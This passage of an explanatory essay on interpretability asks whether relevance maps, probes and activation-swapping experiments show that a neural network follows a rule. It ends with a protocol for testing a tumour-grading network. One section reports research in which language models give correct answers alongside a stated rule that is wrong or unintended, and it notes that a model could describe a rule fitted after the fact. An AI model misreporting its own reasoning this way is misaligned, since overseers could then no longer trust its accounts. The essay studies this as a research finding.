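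Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that some of these failures may not be errors in the maps. A network's score can shift slightly with an irrelevant input even if its answer is always right, and a faithful map should show that shift. LRP might also have done better with rules tuned to these networks than with the general-purpose version they tested.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) masked the low-scoring inputs and trained new networks on the rest. With ideal maps, they could have masked at least 80% of the inputs on average without losing accuracy when the final gate was AND or OR, but only 40% when it was XOR. Masking based on the actual maps often hid required inputs, yet the new networks answered more accurately than the visible inputs should have allowed. They had apparently learned to use the pattern of masked inputs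 as a clue, a leak much like the one Rong and colleagues found in photographs. The order of the scores therefore carried information about the answer, but a high score did not reliably indicate a required input.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

A single score per input cannot represent XOR or matching properly, because the effect of each input depends on the other. For colours of 0 and 1, the matching rule equals

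1 − a − b + 2ab

For two black marks, M's constant is 1, each mark contributes −1, and the pair contributes 2. A method that gives only one score per mark has to divide the pair's 2 between the marks. An equal split gives each mark −1 + 1 = 0, which is M's blank map. For S, each mark contributes 0.5 and the pair contributes nothing. With a separate score for the pair, the two models look quite different even on this one image.

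The same thing happens in text. *SPEX* (2025) gives an example in which "never" and "fails" are positive only in combination. Methods that score each word separately give both a positive score, which hides that neither is positive by itself. But scoring combinations takes a lot of computation. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the number grows rapidly for larger combinations.

Schwenke and Atzmueller tested how much it helps to consider pairs of input values instead of single values. They averaged the relevance scores for each input value at each position, used the averages as weights in a simple classifier, and checked how often the classifier agreed with the network. They then did the same with pairs of values. Agreement rose from 56% to 66% for LRP and from 67% to 75% for Grad-CAM.

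The extra information behind these gains came from averaging over many examples in which the same two values occurred together, not from a single LRP or Grad-CAM map. Neither method scores pairs, so the experimenters made pair scores by copying the single scores into a grid. Some rules also need more than pairs, since an XOR of n inputs can require scores for combinations of all n.

BiLRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues used to study similarity between images, does produce real pairwise scores. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) shows that they can be built from ordinary LRP passes. If m runs over the numbers in the two representations, the score for feature j of one image and feature j′ of the other is

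Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₘ Rⱼₘ × Rⱼ′ₘ

BiLRP suits questions about matching. Suppose a network represents white as (1, 0) and black as (0, 1), and computes similarity by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. Two marks of the same colour score 1, and two of different colours score 0. For two black marks, BiLRP assigns the full score of 1 to the pair, which correctly shows that the score depended on both marks together.

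But suppose another network ignores the entry for white. It also scores 1 for two black marks, and BiLRP gives it the same pairwise map. It scores 0 for two white marks, however, so it isn't using the rule. A single pairwise map can therefore show that two inputs acted jointly without showing which joint condition the score depends on.

### When overlap is some evidence

The best defence of relevance maps gives up the claim of proof. Overlap can still make it more likely that a model uses the rule, provided that the alternatives would have produced a map somewhere else. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

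likelihood ratio = P(map on region, if the model uses the rule) / P(map on region, if it uses a rival procedure)

Multiplying the odds before seeing the map by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose that the tumour network might be checking for ragged edges, measuring size, or reading a hospital label in the corner of the scan. With invented but reasonable numbers:

| Procedure | Probability before | Chance that the map falls on the tumour | Probability after |
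|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged edge (the rule) | 40% | 90% | 62% |
| Size | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Hospital label | 40% | 10% | 7% |

The map is nine times as likely under the rule as under the label (0.9/0.1), so it is good evidence against the label. It is equally likely under the rule and under size (0.9/0.9), so the rule remains exactly twice as likely as size. More maps of the same kind could bring the probability of the label close to zero, but they could never raise the probability of the rule above 67%.

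This is why maps worked so well for the horse photographs. The source tag and the horse were in different places, so a map could distinguish a classifier that used the tag from one that used the horse. Similarly, a map that falls on the right object in a CLEVR-XAI scene is evidence that the network did not use the wrong object.

Schwenke and Atzmueller offer some support for this defence by arguing that XOR is rare in practice. Most image classes require particular parts together (AND) and allow many variants (OR), and a dog in a picture doesn't rule out a cat. Their argument is plausible for naming objects, though they didn't measure how rare XOR is. It is less plausible for comparing, counting or applying a rule with an exception, the tasks where people are most likely to ask whether a model reasons correctly.

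The ratio is also close to one when the rival procedure needs the same region, as with size and edges or the three hypotheses about the Kandinsky Figure, and when the method tends to mark the region regardless of what the model does. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. If so, a bright tumour could receive high relevance even in a network that used the label. Training a network to produce maps on the tumour would weaken the evidence in the same way.

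The ratio can fall below one. If M and S are the only candidates, an LRP-0 map that highlights both black marks rules out M, so the overlap is decisive evidence against the rule.

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues sets a similar limit for complete and linear methods. Because sensitivity and specificity add to at most 1 in the worst case, the likelihood ratio of a positive result (sensitivity divided by 1 minus specificity) cannot exceed 1. The average case can be better. For one family of simple models with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, which is bad but better than guessing.

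People rarely know the two probabilities in the ratio. One way to estimate them is to train some models that use the rule and others that use a rival procedure, then compare their maps. Cardozo and colleagues did something similar with planted cues. Their classifier was 80% accurate for a planted square, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4 if it made both kinds of error equally often. An estimate like this covers only the rival procedures that the models were trained to use.

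## What evidence does show that a model uses a rule?

A model can use a rule in two senses. In the behavioural sense, its answers match the rule's on every input in a stated range. In the internal sense, it also has steps that correspond to the parts of the rule. Two networks can both use the matching rule in the behavioural sense, even though one detects matches and the other subtracts mismatches. Researchers can test a claim about behaviour with new inputs, but to test a claim about internal steps they need experiments on the network's activations.

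### Cases in which one condition decides the answer

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, trained small networks on cases generated from known legal rules. Their main example is a fictional welfare benefit that Bench-Capon introduced in 1993, which covers the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

- They have reached pension age (60 for women, 65 for men).
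- They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have less than £3,000 in capital.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each case listed 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers. In the ordinary datasets, half the people qualified. The experimenters made each of the other people fail one chosen condition and filled in the remaining facts at random, so most failed several conditions at once. For example, a person who failed the distance condition had about a 1.4% chance of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital. A network could therefore reject nearly all such people without using the distance. Bench-Capon had found that four of the six conditions were enough to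 classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

Steging and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using test sets in which a single condition decides the answer. In one, only age and sex vary, and everyone meets the other five conditions. In another, only the type of patient and the distance vary. They also made a second kind of training data, in which every person who does not qualify fails exactly one condition, so a network cannot ignore any of the six and still classify everyone correctly. The table gives average accuracy for networks with one hidden layer.

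| Training data | Ordinary cases | Cases with a single failure | Age and sex set | Patient and distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A network that rejected everyone would score 57.5% on the age and sex set and 50% on the patient and distance set. The network in the top row did no better, although it was right about almost 99% of ordinary cases. Ordinary accuracy also ranks the middle two networks in the wrong order. The one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases has the higher ordinary accuracy, but the one trained on 2,400 single-failure cases comes much closer to the rule.

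The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to these two and dropped the irrelevant numbers, accuracy was above 97% on both dedicated test sets, even with ordinary training data.

Dedicated test sets can also show how a network has learned a condition incorrectly. In Bench-Capon's experiments, a network trained on single-failure cases accepted women from about age 45 and men from about 50. A faithful relevance map of that network could give age a high score, but it would not show that the thresholds were 15 years too low.

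Steging, Renooij and Verheij then applied SHAP to the same kinds of network in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP gave distance about as much weight as the irrelevant numbers, which correctly suggested that the network had missed the condition. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high weight to both patient type and distance, although that network scored only 64% on the patient and distance set. The SHAP values could therefore show that a network was neglecting a relevant fact, but not whether it combined the facts correctly.

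*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* also covers a real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage. The rules depend on ten true-or-false facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks with three hidden layers, trained on about a third of these, were right about 98.23% of ordinary cases. They scored 91.45% on a set that tests imputability, meaning whether the act can be attributed to the person. But the correct answer is "yes" for 87.5% of that set, so a network that ignored imputability would score almost as well. When the act was not imputable, the networks' average output was 0.875, although it should have been 0. (The accuracy figure implies that they were wrong in about two thirds of these cases, which is a lower error rate but still a serious one.)

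Building a dedicated test set requires knowing the rule well enough to isolate its parts, and the set tests only the values it contains. The age and sex set uses ages that are multiples of five, so a network that accepted women from the age of 57 could still get a perfect score. The networks were also tiny and worked on neat tables of facts. Varying one condition while keeping the others fixed is much harder with images.

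### Holding back objects or rules

Another way to test whether a model uses a rule or something it memorised is to leave some cases out of the training data. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) does this with a task in which a network must say whether two objects in a picture are the same. ResNet-50 was right 95.65% of the time when it trained on all 100 objects, but only 66.60% when it trained on five and was tested on the other 95. Guessing would give 50%. The paper's own network, SLOT-DWN, which separates a picture into objects and compares their descriptions bit by bit, scored 99.95% in the first test and 98.59% in the second.

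The two networks perform almost equally well on familiar objects, but only SLOT-DWN learned, from five objects, a comparison that also works on new ones. This result doesn't show what the ResNet-50 trained on all 100 objects learned, because that is a different trained model.

In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) left whole rules out of the training data. A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from eight candidates. Li removed every training problem that involved progression, in which a property such as size steadily increases or decreases. A second version also left out arithmetic rules, in which one value is the sum or difference of others. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

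| Model | One rule withheld: trained rules | One rule withheld: withheld rule | Two rules withheld: trained rules | Two rules withheld: withheld rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (text descriptions) | 92.62 | 47.00 | 93.42 | 31.47 |
| CoPINet (images) | 58.45 | 30.29 | 72.75 | 16.13 |
| Dual-Contrast Network (images) | 56.91 | 36.43 | 77.43 | 23.93 |

Li concludes that such models rely more on memorised patterns than on abstract reasoning. The results show that the models had not learned a general method for finding new rules. But a model can apply constant and progressive patterns without being able to discover arithmetic, so a low score on a withheld rule is not evidence against its use of the rules it was trained on. Progression may also be harder than the remaining rules, which would explain part of the gap. The transformer was trained from scratch for this task, so little can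 be inferred from its scores about large general-purpose models.

### Asking the model for its rule

Language models can also state the rule they are using. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 480 puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, and had to give both the new grid and the rule.

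OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, and people did for 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the middle colour of a row, but Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them by code and returning the second smallest. For a row coded 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 3, 8, the intended rule gives 3 and Claude's gives 5, so one more puzzle could distinguish the two rules.

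The opposite error also occurred when o3 saw the puzzles as images. The model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. A model may therefore describe a rule that it cannot reliably apply.

Beger and colleagues found that the grid agreed with the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This makes the stated rules useful evidence, but a model could find the answer another way and then describe a rule that fits it. A stronger check, which Mayne and colleagues used for explanations in general, is whether the stated rule predicts the model's answers to related inputs. The comparison with people is uneven, since people saw pictures, and about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may state the intended rule more often.

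### Probing

Researchers looking for evidence about a model's internal steps often start with probing. They freeze a trained network, record its activations for many inputs, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from its activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

Eren and colleagues probed SLOT-DWN on puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. Each puzzle had a single rule, which changed one attribute (shape, size, shade or rotation) in one direction (along rows, columns or either diagonal). The table shows how often a probe identified the direction. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The random layers have the same general design as the trained ones but were never trained.

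| Activations | Familiar shapes | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Object descriptions, before the network compares them | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison layer, trained | 80.7% | 72.4% |
| Comparison layer, random | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| Next layer, trained | 86.4% | 80.3% |
| Next layer, random | 71.4% | 65.8% |

The comparison layer's 80.7% is weak evidence that it learned to recognise the rule's direction, because a random layer gets 75.9%. Training added only about five percentage points, and only two on new shapes. The next layer gives stronger evidence, because training added about 15 points for both kinds of shape. Probes for the changing attribute averaged 79.3% on the object descriptions and 81.4% on the later layer, so most of the information about that attribute was available before the network compared anything.

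Even a clear improvement over a random layer shows only that the information is there, and the network may not use it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cites a finding that, in image transformers that count objects, information can become readable at one depth and affect the answer at another. In the extreme case, a neuron could record a property perfectly but connect to nothing later in the network. A probe would find the property, but deleting the neuron would not change the answer.

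### Swapping internal activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal step by changing that step and observing the effect. In an interchange intervention, they use activation patching, the method Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used to check RelP, to copy activations from one run into another. They also make the same swap in an algorithm that they think the network follows. If the network and the algorithm give the same answers after such swaps, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

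*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a task that suits this test. The input has two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the results.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BC | same | different | no |
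| DE, FF | different | same | no |
| AA, BC, with the result for the first pair taken from DE, FF | different | different | yes |

The prediction is strong because the network answers "no" to both original inputs, so copying an answer from one run to the other could not produce "yes". If the activations that are thought to represent the first pair produce "yes", and also do so for many other inputs, they behave like that step of the algorithm.

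A step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often search for a direction in the space of activations, a weighted combination of neurons, where swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used such a search to study how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the months, and found that it uses ordinary base-10 addition. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after a swap.

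The search for a direction can also seem to succeed when it hasn't. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose it also records the subject's gender in a neuron that affects nothing. With made-up numbers, let the gender neuron be −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and let a second neuron be −1 for any singular subject. The model writes "is" if the second neuron is negative and "are" if it is positive.

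An experimenter now tests the absurd rule that women take "are" by searching for a direction that makes the swaps work. The search finds the sum of the two neurons, which is −4 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Changing the sum from −4 to 2 along this direction adds 3 to each neuron. The second neuron goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are" after "the man", as the rule predicts for this swap. But the model never uses gender to choose a verb, and the intervention connected the two neurons by changing both at once.

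In this example, ordinary sentences are enough to show that the rule is false, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". A false account of the internal steps is harder to detect when it agrees with the model's ordinary answers. Sutter and colleagues found spurious features of this kind in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear combinations of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had already shown that a search allowed to use any reversible transformation, however complicated, can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues conclude that agreement under swaps is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. A high score is therefore more convincing when the search was simple, the swaps also work on inputs that the search did not use, and a false rule fails the same test.

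### Relevance for concepts and relations

Probes and swaps test a step that somebody has already thought of. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, can suggest new steps to test. It runs LRP as usual down to a chosen hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one channel (the feature map of one filter), sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels, which produces a separate relevance map for that channel. The method also collects the images in which the channel had the highest relevance, and a person looks at them to name the concept it responds to.

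Separate maps can show details that are lost in a combined map. In the two-input network used to explain LRP, a map for each hidden neuron would show that x₁ scored zero only because two contributions cancelled.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map mostly marked the head. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) divided the relevance among channels that the experimenters named "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and the dots on the body contributed most. This is much more informative than the ordinary map, but the method assumes that each channel encodes one concept, the names depend on human judgement, and any faults in the LRP rules carry over to the scores. A list of concepts also doesn't show how the network combines them. A model that required both dots and a red spot could have the same list as one that accepted either.

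CoReX, the method of Finzel and colleagues, adds logical rules about where the concepts lie. These rules agreed with the networks' answers on 98.6% to 100% of the images. This agreement is less impressive because Finzel and colleagues apparently learned the rules from the same images, and their program can store an example that no general rule covers.

The CoReX masking experiment is a better test. It switched off the filters that CoReX classed as irrelevant, then also those in CoReX's rules, and measured the network's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification.

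| Task | Irrelevant filters off | Rule filters also off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces, training images | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal or scrambled faces, test images | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue, test images | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network needed the filters for concepts in the rules to recognise scrambled faces, which have the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. A useful control would switch off the same number of relevant filters that do not appear in the rules. For teapots and vases, the network did just as well without the filters for concepts such as "spout" and "handle", so it could not have depended on the rule "the spout is right of the handle". Even for faces, the experiment tests the concepts but not the relation between them. Testing the relation would require moving the nose and checking whether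 the network's answer changes as the rule predicts.

### A protocol for testing a rule

Suppose, as before, that a network grades tumour scans, and we want to know whether it calls a tumour suspicious because its edge is ragged. A relevance map is a good starting point, but the evidence comes from the steps after it.

The first step is to state the rule and its range precisely enough to test. "Ragged tumours are suspicious" is too vague. The statement should specify how ragged the edge must be, which scanners and hospitals the rule covers, and what the answer should be in borderline cases.

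**2. Maps can help find candidate cues.** The next step is to compute maps for many scans and for more than one class, then sort the maps into groups. If the maps highlight the tumour, its edge, size and brightness are all candidates. If some highlight a hospital label, the label is a candidate too. The maps may miss cues that matter, so people who know the data should also suggest candidates.

**3. An experimenter can build inputs that separate the candidate rules.** Suppose the network calls a large, ragged tumour suspicious in a scan that carries a cancer hospital's label. The table shows what the network would output under each of four possible rules if the experimenter changed the scan.

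| Change to the scan | Ragged edge | Large size | Hospital label | Ragged or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | suspicious | suspicious | suspicious | suspicious |
| Edge made smooth | not | suspicious | suspicious | suspicious |
| Tumour made small | suspicious | not | suspicious | suspicious |
| Label removed | suspicious | suspicious | not | suspicious |
| Edge made smooth and tumour made small | not | not | suspicious | not |

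Every column is different, so we can identify the rule from the answers if it is one of these four. The last row is needed because no single change affects a network that accepts either cue.

Collecting more scans in which the cues always agree does not help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines this problem with images of digits whose ink is red exactly when the digit is large. It proves that an auditor who sees only such images, however many, can always end up with an account that, for some network consistent with the images, mispredicts at least 36% of a set of swaps inside the network.

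**4. The edits need their own controls.** Smoothing a tumour's edge may leave artifacts that the network has never encountered. One control is to make a similar edit to healthy tissue, where the rule predicts no change in the output. Real scans of small ragged tumours and large smooth ones are better still, if they exist.

**5. Researchers should write down their predictions before running the network**, including how many failures would count against the rule. Otherwise they can easily explain away each failure as a borderline case or a bad edit.

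**6. The sixth step is to run the test and count the failures.** With the invented probabilities used earlier, the ragged-edge rule had a probability of 62% after one map highlighted the tumour. If smoothing the edge has a 90% chance of changing the answer under that rule and a 10% chance under size or the label, then seeing the answer change raises the rule's probability from 62% to 94%.

The number of cases also limits the conclusion. If the network agrees with the rule on all n independent cases tested, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 3/n of cases of that kind. Edited versions of the same scan don't count as independent cases. Agreement on all of 30 scans is therefore compatible with a disagreement rate of almost 10%, while 300 scans lower the limit to 1%.

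**7. A claim about internal steps requires a test of those steps.** For the tumour network, the experimenter could find activations that represent raggedness, using an untrained network as a control, and then copy those activations from a scan of a smooth tumour into the run for a ragged one. If the network uses the rule, its answer should change, but a similar swap for size should leave it unchanged.

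If some of the predictions about the network are wrong, the errors may suggest a different rule, for example that the network counts an edge as ragged only in large tumours. The new rule has to be tested on new scans, because it was made to fit the old ones.
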